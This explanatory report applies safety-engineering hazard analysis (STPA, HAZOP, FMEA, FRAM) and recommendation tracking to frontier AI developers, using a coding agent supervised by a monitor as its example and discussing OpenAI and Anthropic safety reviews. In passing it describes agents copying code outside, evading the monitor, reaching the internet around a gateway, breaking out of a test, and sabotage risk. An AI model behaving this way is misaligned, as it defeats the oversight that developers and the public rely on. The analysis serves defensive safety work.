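Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that HAZOP, fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. She has an obvious interest in STPA, but the case of the agent and its monitor supports her point. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because the people and machines in charge of a process did not keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything broke.

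The work has four stages, which Mylius describes for AI systems. First, the team lists losses, the outcomes that the company and others cannot accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" to mean a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the coding agent, one loss is that the company can no longer control its own codebase, and a corresponding hazard is that unreviewed code is running inside the monitor. The team then inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that unreviewed code must never run inside the monitor.

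Second, the team draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. The safety team controls the agent through permissions and stop orders, and gets feedback through alerts. The engineer controls the agent by approving or refusing changes, and gets feedback through the agent's requests. The agent controls the codebase. This diagram uses the same boxes as the first one, but it makes missing feedback easier to see. For example, the safety team gets no feedback on how carefully engineers are reading the requests.

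Third, the team takes each order and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the order to stop the agent, these are:

- Nobody gives the order. The agent copies code to an outside site, and the safety team lets it continue.
- Giving the order causes harm. The agent is halfway through replacing the login system, and stopping it leaves the system open to anyone.
- The order comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence. The safety team stops the agent after it has merged the harmful code.
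- The order lasts for the wrong length of time. Someone restarts the agent before anyone has removed the code.

Fourth, the team works out why each of these might happen. The stop order could be late because the monitor waits for the session to end, because the alert sits behind 300 others, or because the person on duty needs a manager's consent. The safety team might also wrongly believe that the agent has no network access because they are using last month's diagram. STPA users call this a flaw in the process model, which is the controller's picture of what it controls.

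Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a very similar coding agent and highlighted the same problem of stopping the agent too late. Two of their scenarios involve failures that a more reliable stop button would not fix. In one, the controller recognises the need to stop the agent but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the signal exists but arrives late or gets lost.

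A good HAZOP team applying "late" to the stop order would find some of these scenarios, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA can identify the causes he found. STPA leads the team to ask why a competent person would give the wrong order, but it produces no ranking and does not cover disks and other small parts as closely as FMEA does. A company short of time could reasonably use STPA for permissions and stop orders, HAZOP for approvals and network traffic, and FMEA for the gateway and the monitor.

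### Gaps in the rules and drift in practice

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two less familiar methods. One, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist mainly as a description. The analyst reads the description and checks whether each order has someone to give it and some feedback, and whether it conflicts with other orders.

AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer, using published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and legislation. They first recorded what this description left out, then checked its requirements against other evidence, including whistleblower accounts. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

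The published material was fairly detailed about safeguards such as sandboxes and code review. There, the open questions were mostly about quantity, for instance whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is acceptable for an agent that acts much faster. The material was thinner on who is in charge. Four tasks had no named owner:

- keeping the access policy up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries;
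- pausing or restricting a deployment;
- reporting incidents.

The researchers also found someone with authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to shrink it. In the coding-agent example, this would mean that a manager could add a site to the approved list in an emergency, but nobody would be responsible for removing it. Companies may well have such people and not mention them. Outsiders can't tell, so companies have good reason to publish more about who holds these powers.

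The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is for systems in which ordinary variation can combine to cause problems even when nothing fails. The analyst lists the activities that make up the work and traces how variation in one affects the others. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it and monitoring it, and identified four ways in which safety could erode.

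Safeguards can drift together when the same policies govern the agent's instructions, its sandbox, the review rules and the alert thresholds. Over several months, people grant exceptions, switch off alerts that never lead to a finding, and keep the same number of reviewers while the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure for speed, so they weaken every safeguard at once and the second no longer catches what the first missed.

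The second is sudden. The company replaces the model overnight, but the monitor still has settings that suit the old one.

The third comes from the codebase. The agent learns what is normal from existing code, and it wrote a growing share of that code. If it tends to make a certain mistake, its tests may come to treat that mistake as correct.

The last concerns the reviewer, who reads the agent's explanation along with the code and so tends to check whether the code fits the explanation. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because the explanation can sway a careful reader too. In the example, an easy remedy would be to show the engineer the code first, and the explanation only after they have made a provisional decision.

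These patterns are plausible, but the study doesn't show that any of them has happened. FRAM is meant for work that analysts can observe, but these analysts had only published accounts of how the work is supposed to be done. They also had to set aside the method's assumption that technology behaves consistently, because AI agents don't. To their credit, they report two patterns they dropped, one because it was unrealistic with the safeguards in place and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

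A company could check for drift fairly easily. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the volume of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity, and the time between an alert and a response. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures would help an attacker.

### Who did these studies

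The researchers who did these AI analyses worked outside the companies whose systems they modelled. Carlucci and colleagues, a team of four from Oxford, the research organisation SaferAI and independent research, warn that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also declined to rank the hazards they found, because nobody outside a developer has the data to say how often they occur.

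Mylius worked alone, on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Five people in a volunteer-style research taskforce at Arcadia Impact wrote *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

Fillingham took part in both this study and the later one with Carlucci, and both groups thank Mylius for his advice. Their agreement that STPA suits AI is therefore weaker evidence than three independent endorsements would be.

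Barrett and colleagues wrote a set of prompts to help analysts think of AI-specific causes in the fourth stage of STPA. The prompts cover the control loop: how the controller makes decisions, what it believes about the process, how the process itself behaves, and what could go wrong with the orders, the feedback and the delays between them. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, but did not produce a full analysis of a frontier developer.

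The prompts cover a simple loop in normal operation. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or controllers that combine people and AI. The coding agent could involve all three, since several copies may run at once, it can change training code with approval, and an AI monitor and a human reviewer both supervise it. A team could still use the prompts for each loop separately, but it would have to look for interactions between the loops without their help.

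None of the three studies shows what an analysis would find with full access, or what it would cost an AI company. The best figure on cost Mylius offers comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement made with hindsight and doesn't include an estimate of how many incidents the analysis would have missed.

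Mylius proposes a similar pilot for AI. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare their list with the hazards the company already knew about, and record the time spent. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A frontier developer could easily do this, and the result would be more informative than another study based on public documents.

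### Handing the work to a language model

Much of a hazard analysis is repetitive work that suits a language model. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an adapted form of STPA for an app that recommends hiking trails. They derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from 20 stakeholder groups. The model took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under a person's supervision.

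The low price covers only listing the hazards, which is the easy part. Someone still had to judge which hazards mattered, and the researchers designed controls for only three of them. They also didn't test whether the list was complete. For the coding agent, a team with 1,159 hazards to read would be in much the same position as the engineer with 200 approval requests.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to make a model's analysis more thorough. Their program creates four blanks for every order in the control structure, one for each type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each blank or explain why that type doesn't apply, so it can't skip one. But the model also draws the control structure, and if it leaves out the safety team, the program creates no blanks for that team's orders.

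The researchers ran five models on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models listed from 45 unsafe actions per system (GPT-4o) to 183 (Claude Sonnet 4). When the researchers repeated the runs for four of the models, the counts mostly stayed close to their first values, so the fourfold difference came mainly from the choice of model. No safety engineer had scored the results, so nobody knows how many of the extra entries were real hazards rather than padding. All five models were well behind the best available by the time the study appeared.

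Even comparing two lists was difficult. An early version of the program matched entries by their labels and reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words worked better but still found far fewer matches than comparing by meaning, with gaps of 43 to 61 percentage points. Any figure for how well two analyses agree therefore depends heavily on who or what decides whether two hazards are the same.

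Earlier attempts at automation give reason for caution. Pasman and Rogers report that engineers judged only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios from one rule-based HAZOP program to be correct and useful, although developers of other programs claimed much better results. They also recall that Trevor Kletz, one of the engineers present at the start of HAZOP, warned that a serious hazard may depend on something a team member knows but the diagram doesn't show. Today's language models are far more capable than those programs, but someone still has to tell them that colleagues run the agent under their own accounts.

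Models are most useful before and after the meeting. A model can draft the worksheet so that people spend their time correcting it, and can later look for rows they missed. Team members should write down some scenarios of their own before they see the draft, because a long, fluent list can seem complete. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios, and likewise caution that this can skew which ones analysts consider.

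### How much the methods miss

The most direct way to test an analysis is to compare it with what later went wrong, or with incidents the team didn't look at. Shebl and colleagues did this at two English hospitals, where two teams had used FMEA on the prescribing, giving and monitoring of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams had thought of many ways to give the drug wrongly but overlooked not giving it at all, which is the first thing a HAZOP team would consider under the guide word "no".

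The comparison is limited by a small sample and incomplete records, since hospital staff don't report every incident. But *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result at a UK radiotherapy centre, whose own FMEA failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, about a third.

The figures for HAZOP look better but measure something else. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, describes a case in which two teams each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. If the teams had been independent, this would suggest that each found about 95% of all such scenarios and that both missed only about one in 400. But teams with similar training and the same drawings tend to miss the same scenarios, which comparing their lists can't reveal. The 5% figure also comes from one company's account of its own experience.

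More usefully, the consultancy also says that teams miss scenarios mostly because they study only normal, continuous operation and skip start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited have this gap. Equivalents for the coding agent include the hour after a new model goes live, an emergency repair at night when people bypass review, and a day when the monitor is down. A team could add these to its diagram with little effort, and should probably do so before trying a more elaborate method.

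None of the AI studies gives a comparable percentage for STPA. They show that analysts can find plausible scenarios, but not what share of real incidents those scenarios would cover. An AI company with a few years of incident records could measure that share by giving the team a description of the system as it was two years ago, withholding the later incidents, and counting how many the team's scenarios cover.

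Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research found low reliability, or repeatability, for some of the team methods used in health care. In the antibiotic study, the FMEA teams' estimates of how often failures happened also had little relation to how often staff reported them.

Repeating an analysis seems to help. A study of Indonesian oil and gas facilities, *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), found that teams identified safeguards more completely over successive revalidations. The evidence concerns safeguards rather than hazards, and plants that change slowly, but it still suggests treating a first analysis of a new kind of system as a draft. Pasman and Rogers similarly conclude that, because no HAZOP can guarantee completeness,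 companies need to keep learning from near misses and upsets afterwards.

### Capabilities that nobody designed

Critics can object that this kind of analysis assumes a known design, which a frontier model lacks, and that the next version may behave in new ways. Barrett and colleagues similarly say that traditional methods have worked best where most behaviour is predictable and systems do not learn or develop new capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues set aside HAZOP partly because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary, and set aside FMEA because it deals with the failures of individual parts.

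The objection is right about the model but weaker for the system around it, because people designed the approval process, the gateway and the stop order, and a team can write down the purpose of each. Tying an approval to the exact text of the code is a good idea however clever the agent becomes.

A team can also describe a dangerous outcome without knowing how the agent would bring it about. For example, applying "other than" to network traffic suggests that the agent might reach the internet by some route other than the gateway. This would be serious whatever the route, and it is not far-fetched, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. The next column of the worksheet is harder to fill in, because whether a second firewall would help depends on how the agent got past the first one.

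Here the team has to rely on assumptions about what the agent can do, and it should write them down. Beside the gateway's entry, it might record that the agent cannot find unknown flaws in network software, along with the supporting test, its date and the model version. If a later model passes that test, the team can see which rows of the worksheet no longer hold. Mylius similarly argues that because each STPA scenario links back to an order, a hazard and a loss, analysts can find which conclusions a change affects without starting again.

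Carlucci and colleagues include a more general hazard, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities. Their constraint requires the company to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The constraint covers capabilities nobody has thought of, but only if the company can detect them. A hazard analysis can show where a new capability would matter most, but someone still has to test for it.

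The objection is strongest when the agent works against the safeguards. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this would not hold if an agent adapted its behaviour to evade the monitor. HAZOP and FMEA have a similar weakness, because a team that lists accidents can overlook what a determined opponent would try. People skilled at breaking into systems are more likely to think of it. Before the company switches on network access, it could give such people the finished worksheet and a copy of the system, and ask them to cause one of the listed losses by a route that isn't in the worksheet.

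## How recommendations are tracked until they are closed

A hazard analysis improves safety only if someone carries out its recommendations. By then the team has usually returned to its ordinary work, and the people who must pay for the changes may not have attended any of the sessions. Paragraph (e)(5) of OSHA's chemical rule therefore requires employers to have a system for tracking each recommendation until it is resolved.

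The employer must address the team's findings promptly and document what it will do. It must write a schedule for this work, complete it as soon as possible, and document how it resolved each recommendation. The employer must also tell operators, maintenance staff and other employees about changes that may affect their work.

The rule doesn't specify how many days any of this may take. It also doesn't require a named owner for each recommendation, but a company needs one, because otherwise no specific person is responsible for a missed deadline.

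### One recommendation from start to finish

In the coding-agent example, an engineer could approve one version of the code and the agent could merge another. The team recommended that any edit should cancel the approval. A usable record of that recommendation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Any edit after approval cancels the approval |
| Reason | Unreviewed code could run with an approval attached |
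| Owner | The engineer in charge of the approval service |
| Due | Before the agent gets permission to merge code |
| Decision | Accepted |
| Protection until then | An engineer merges all code, as now |
| People to tell | Everyone who reviews the agent's code, and the night-time support staff |
| Work done | New version of the approval service, with its date and version number |
| Check | A tester edits an approved change in the live system and tries to merge it |
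| Result | Blocked or merged, with the tester's name and the date |

Telling people about the change matters because reviewers who haven't heard about it will see their approvals disappear, assume the tool is broken, and ask someone to turn the new feature off.

The tracking record should also list the protection in place while a recommendation is open. OSHA's rule requires employers to repair defective equipment before using it again, or to repair it in a safe and timely manner while taking the steps needed to keep operation safe. Paragraph (e)(5) sets no such condition for open recommendations, but an AI developer could sensibly adopt one. For example, if the approval service is three months late, the agent's new permission should be delayed by three months too.

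Some recommendations also depend on others. For example, the daily limit on approval requests depends on first blocking unanswered merges, so the record for the limit should list that fix as a condition. Otherwise, the limit could take effect first and make the system worse, even if both owners met their deadlines.

### Grounds for declining

An employer doesn't have to accept everything the team asks for. Under OSHA's enforcement guidance from the 1990s, it may decline a recommendation if it can show in writing, with adequate evidence, that at least one of four things is true:

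- the analysis behind the recommendation contains material factual errors;
- the recommendation isn't needed to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors;
- another measure would give enough protection;
- the recommendation is infeasible.

An employer that declines a recommendation must tell the team and deal quickly with anything the team recommends in reply. The team can then object if the alternative measure has the same flaw as the original safeguard.

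An AI developer could use almost the same list. The main change would be to the second ground, which covers only workers because OSHA's job is to protect workers. A developer would also have to consider users and the public. A launch date isn't a ground for declining a recommendation, though a developer might be tempted to call a recommendation infeasible when it only can't be completed before launch.

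A written refusal also records the assumption behind it. If the company declines to add a second firewall because the agent can't find unknown flaws in network software, it should reopen the recommendation when a later model can find them. Nobody would know to do this if the record contained only the word "declined".

### A recommendation that was complete only on paper

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, described how this process can fail in its 2016 report on an explosion at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, owned by the company Williams. The plant had two reboilers, heat exchangers that used hot water to boil propane for a distillation column.

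In 2001, Williams fitted valves that let it shut off one reboiler for cleaning while the other kept running. The reboilers' only protection from excess pressure was a relief valve on the column, and closing the new valves cut the idle reboiler off from it.

A hazard analysis team noticed the problem in 2006 and recommended securing valves open so that pressure could always escape to the relief valve. Plants do this with car seals, which are simple locks or ties that show if someone has moved a valve. Williams recorded the recommendation as complete, but it had sealed open only the valves on the running reboiler, and the standby reboiler could still be shut off completely.

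The team that did the next analysis, in 2011, didn't catch the mistake. A team that revalidates an older analysis usually starts with the earlier worksheets and the list of closed recommendations. If the list shows that the plant has sealed the valves, the team counts the seals as a safeguard in the new worksheet, and the scenario looks less urgent than before. These records are then worse than none, because a team starting from scratch might have asked about the valves again.

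By June 2013, the standby reboiler had been out of use for 16 months, and liquid propane had collected inside it without anyone knowing. While investigating a drop in hot water flow, a supervisor probably opened the hot water valves to the standby reboiler. The trapped propane heated up and expanded, and about three minutes later the reboiler burst. The explosion and fire killed two workers, and 167 people reported injuries.

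Someone with a copy of the recommendation could have found the error in a few minutes by walking to the standby reboiler. The recommendation was also weak, because workers have to shut off a reboiler to clean it, and a seal that holds its valves open gets in the way. A relief valve on each reboiler would have protected it whatever position the other valves were in.

### Checking the running system

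A company should record "complete" and "verified" separately. The owner can mark the work complete, but someone else should verify it by testing the system people actually use. In the coding-agent example, the new approval service might work in the main codebase but not run in an older one that the agent can also change. The owner would report the work as complete in good faith, and only a test in both codebases would show the gap.

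OSHA already requires a good record of this kind for equipment inspections, listing the date, the inspector's name, the equipment's serial number, what the inspector did and the result. The rule does not require an equivalent record for closing a recommendation. If Williams had needed a serial number to close the 2006 recommendation, someone would have had to record whether the work covered one reboiler or two.

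A few simple figures show whether a tracking system works, although managers can distort most of them:

- **Number overdue.** A manager can reduce this by moving the dates, so the record should keep the original date and count the changes.
- **Age of the oldest.** This is better than the average age. If ten recommendations have been open for 300 days and a new analysis adds 30 more, the average falls from 300 days to 75 although the company has fixed nothing.
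- **Share declined.** No particular level is right. A share near zero may mean that the team asks only for what it expects to get. A high share of declined recommendations about severe hazards would need explaining.
- **Share verified.** This is the share of completed recommendations that someone other than the owner has tested in the running system.
- **Share repeated.** This counts recommendations in a new analysis that an earlier one had already made. If the company had marked the earlier ones complete, its checks aren't working.

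The last figure is probably the most informative, but it depends on the new team checking for itself. At Williams, the figure would have been zero in 2011.

### OpenAI's reply to its reviewers

Outsiders can rarely follow a recommendation to an AI developer this closely. One of the fullest public examples concerns gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and retrain it. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards after release, so recommendations needed to be resolved beforehand, as with a new chemical plant before startup.

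OpenAI retrained the model as a capable attacker might, to see whether it would reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers called highly urgent.

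An appendix gives reasons for declining the other three urgent ones:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| In every evaluation, let the model make several attempts and use the best | It had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything |
| Drop ProtocolQA, a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, from the criteria for dangerous capability | The test measured something the others didn't, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
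| Compare the model with closed models, scoring each refusal as zero | Closed models hardly ever refused these harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would show little |

Most of these reasons are the kind OSHA asks for. In the first, OpenAI argues that the extra work isn't needed, and in the third it disputes a fact. But "Out of scope for this release" doesn't address whether the reviewer was right. It would be acceptable with a date for revisiting the criteria, but the appendix doesn't give one. The appendix also gives no reasons for the eight recommendations that OpenAI neither acted on nor had to treat as urgent.

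METR (2025) published its own account, which can be compared with OpenAI's. METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted 9 of these as incorporated, but METR's own table adds up to 8. OpenAI incorporated five of METR's seven recommendations on drawing out the model's full capabilities, but only two of its six requests for additional tests.

The difference of one probably comes from a recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's appendix lists the criteria as clarified. METR calls the recommendation partly addressed, because OpenAI still hadn't published which scores would count as High and had described its decision as a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them.

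This was arguably the most important of the 17, because outsiders who don't know the threshold can't check the finding that the model stayed below it. Someone who read only OpenAI's appendix would have thought the matter was closed.

The two accounts also differ on a smaller point, the charts METR requested to show how scores on biology and cyber tests rise when the model gets more computing effort. OpenAI's appendix describes charts for both kinds of test. METR found them for one evaluation in the published paper but still counted the recommendation as implemented. Even a careful outside reviewer may give credit for partial work, so a register should record what the developer did as well as the status.

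The overall acceptance rate of one half means less than it seems to, because the list of recommendations excluded slow and expensive changes from the start. OpenAI had told reviewers that a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

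OpenAI asked for one cut, to a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because it treats drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the cut and reported that its conclusions hadn't changed, but the passage dealt with how OpenAI had followed up the recommendation on criteria, the only urgent recommendation still open.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, and it has reviewed several other Anthropic reports since. METR grades each problem it finds as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is one that would make METR reject the report's main conclusion.

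METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also labels some problems as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had reported that the model was less likely than earlier ones to refuse work on AI safety research, and METR objected that the report didn't explain why. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic explained in private, but readers can't see the explanation.

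Another case is better documented. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor and published the figure. This is close to a good closing record because it includes what remained undone and why the reviewer accepted it.

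METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows how an issue can close too early. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Its report said that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first given other answers, and one of them had still not answered directly after follow-up questions.

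METR called this a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. To its credit, METR published both versions on the same day and explained the difference. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers and promises another review if the corrected report differs in ways that affect its opinion. Still, a stricter system would keep the issue open until the corrected report was public.

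The lowest answer employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 reassuring answers were compatible with a risk of 1% or 40%. In its review, METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", using a larger sample and more neutral wording, and collecting better information on how much each person had used the model. It also wanted Anthropic to report other early signs of faster progress, such as research spending and gains in the efficiency of its algorithms.

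As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has not replied to these recommendations one by one as OpenAI did, so outsiders can't count how many it accepted or declined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks outside reviewers to recommend ways of reducing risk, but doesn't require the company to answer them. Requiring a response within, say, 60 days would be a small addition to the policy and would take little effort.

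METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought that the report's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the months the model had been in public use without any credible report of such automation. A developer could treat METR's agreement as approval and ignore its criticism and recommendations. The recommendations matter most for the next model, because the company will have to decide before that model has had months of public use.

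### Safeguards that weren't running

Anthropic's policy includes a promise that comes close to verification. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to record noteworthy deviations and report them, usually in a later Risk Report. It also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

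In a serious case from the August 2026 report, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons weren't running on platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, puts the gap at eleven months.

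Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also acknowledged that the February report hadn't considered these platforms, and that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting a published safety rating, which few companies would do voluntarily. But a promise to report deviations covers only those the company notices. For most of the eleven months, part of the system lacked the filters described in the documents, much like the missing seals at Williams. METR's review of the February report couldn't have caught this because it didn't cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

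A fairly inexpensive remedy would be to list, for every safeguard in a Risk Report, all the places where people can reach the models, and to send a harmless test message through each one to see whether the filter responds. Making the list is the hard part, so the test should start from the company's records of where its models run rather than the safety team's list of where the filters are supposed to be.

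### Goals with public grades

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The policy describes these as public goals that the company will grade openly, not as hard commitments. The company may change them but will try not to lower them just because it can't meet them. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get an unredacted version.

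The Roadmap is the closest thing to a public schedule of actions from any frontier developer. Anthropic keeps a log of changes to it, and the first four entries, from April and May 2026, show both the value and the weakness of this arrangement.

Two entries record goals that Anthropic met. It had promised to launch ambitious research projects on security, and it selected and began two. It had also promised an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards, which it sent to its leadership on 29 March. Both goals were easy to verify because one required starting projects and the other producing a document, but meeting them had not yet made any model safer.

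Anthropic then gave itself six weeks to set a follow-up goal on data retention or announce that it wouldn't. Within that time, it announced that it would not set one. It said it was undertaking a major project on data retention for some future models and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but the work no longer has a public deadline, and outsiders can't follow its progress.

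The last entry moves the target date for the first phase of the security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026. Anthropic wanted to use the same people for a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, one of the ideas under study, would be feasible within one or two years. This reasoning resembles OSHA's ground that another measure would give enough protection, but only Anthropic can judge whether the broader programme will do more good. It was sensible to announce the delay before the deadline passed.

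GovAI, a research centre that analysed the 2026 policy, thinks on balance that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. This seems right for research goals, which can fail for reasons nobody could foresee, but is less convincing for known gaps in existing safeguards. A developer that finds a missing filter should set a firm date for installing it and decide what to switch off if the date passes.

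### Checks on whether a developer followed its own rules

The roughly annual outside check of Anthropic's procedures could show whether Risk Reports appeared on time and whether staff had a way to report violations. It might not reveal a missing filter, and the policy doesn't commit the company to publishing the results.

An earlier review by the company itself gives an idea of what these checks can find. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short during the first year of the policy, up to October 2024:

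- It finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy, which the policy could be read as allowing only after a formal change.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- Tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. For the missing techniques, it began to track the gaps systematically. In the other three cases, it changed the policy by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarifying the rule on tests, and noting that its methods couldn't yet measure the margin with confidence.

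Each change may have been an improvement. Anthropic argued that the extra three days had produced better evaluations, and rules shouldn't force people to rush. But when a company closes a finding by rewriting the requirement, the record should list it separately from findings closed by changing what the company does, and the company should have a very good explanation for the rewrite.

The EU Code requires a similar check, with a more definite follow-up. Signatories must regularly assess whether they have followed their own safety framework. The assessment must cover any lapses, the reasons for them, and the corrective measures needed. If it shows a risk that the signatory will break the framework again, it must also include a remediation plan. The Code's publication provisions cover summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, so the public may never see these plans or learn whether companies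 carried them out.

### Should developers publish the full list?

No frontier developer is known to publish a complete register of its open safety recommendations. Outsiders see the recommendations that reviewers choose or are allowed to publish, the goals a company sets for itself, and the failures it reports afterwards. They can't see what the developer's own staff asked for, which requests the executives declined, or how long the oldest request has been open.

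A public register would make it harder to forget a recommendation. Anthropic makes the same argument for its Roadmap, which it hopes will be a "forcing function" for work that spans several departments and competes with commercial priorities. A register would also show when a reviewer repeats a recommendation. For example, if METR recommended a better employee survey in one report and again a year later, readers could see this without comparing two long documents.

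Security is the strongest argument against publication. An attacker who read the entry "the filter doesn't cover the contractor platform, due in March" would learn where to attack and how long the weakness would last. Anthropic redacts its Roadmap partly for this reason.

Publication could also make people less candid. Engineers who expect journalists and lawyers to read their recommendations may write "consider reviewing the alert settings" instead of "nobody reads the alerts", and managers may discourage them from writing anything at all. The METR reviews suggest that this worry is realistic. Anthropic's report didn't mention that some of its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems. Anthropic told METR this privately, and METR then published it with Anthropic's permission.

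Both arguments apply mainly to publishing the text of open recommendations. They are much weaker against publishing the number of recommendations open and overdue, the age of the oldest, and the share declined on each ground, all broken down by severity. A developer could give the full text to its regulator and outside reviewers, who would test a sample of closed entries in the running system. It could publish each recommendation once someone had verified the fix, much as software companies often disclose a security flaw after repairing it.

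Declined recommendations need a different rule, since there is no repair to wait for. A developer that declines a recommendation because it isn't needed should be able to publish it immediately, with the reason. If the developer believes that publishing the recommendation would help an attacker, it also believes that the weakness is real, and it should have to explain to the regulator why it is leaving the weakness unfixed.

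## How scheduled reassessment works

Revalidation is a scheduled review in which a team checks whether the hazard analysis still fits the system. Closing every recommendation from an analysis doesn't ensure this, because the system can change afterward.

*Regulatory Requirements and Expectations for PHA Revalidation* (2012), by the consultancy Primatech, summarises OSHA's rule and letters on the subject. According to this summary, the team has to check that the analysis matches the current process and that it deals adequately with the hazards. The second check matters because an analysis can be wrong from the start, and a team that looks only for later changes won't notice the original error.

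In a 1998 letter, OSHA confirmed that a company's team may revise the existing analysis instead of starting over each time, as long as it documents the revalidation.

### Gathering what has happened since

Reassessment begins with records. *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023), a handbook from the industry-funded Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), tells teams to review change records, incident reports, maintenance records, audit results and performance figures. They should also look for organisational changes that did not go through management of change. For example, if a plant halves its night shift, an analysis that relies on two operators responding to an alarm no longer holds, even though the equipment is unchanged.

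OSHA's 1998 letter, as Primatech summarises it, adds several checks. The team should confirm that:

- every modification went through management of change and appears in the analysis;
- the procedures that the analysis relies on are adequate, and people follow them;
- the company has carried out the earlier recommendations;
- the lessons of incident investigations have reached the analysis;
- the written information on the process is complete and current.

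OSHA also encourages a field check, in which someone compares the analysis with the actual equipment. Only encouraging this check seems too weak, given the missing seals at Williams.

Suppose the company with the coding agent revalidates its analysis six months after giving the agent network access. The log of approved changes lists 30 to the agent's tools and permissions, but the configuration history, which the software keeps automatically, shows 37. The team should start with the seven changes missing from the log, because nobody has assessed them, and then investigate how they were made without approval.

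### Judging the earlier analysis

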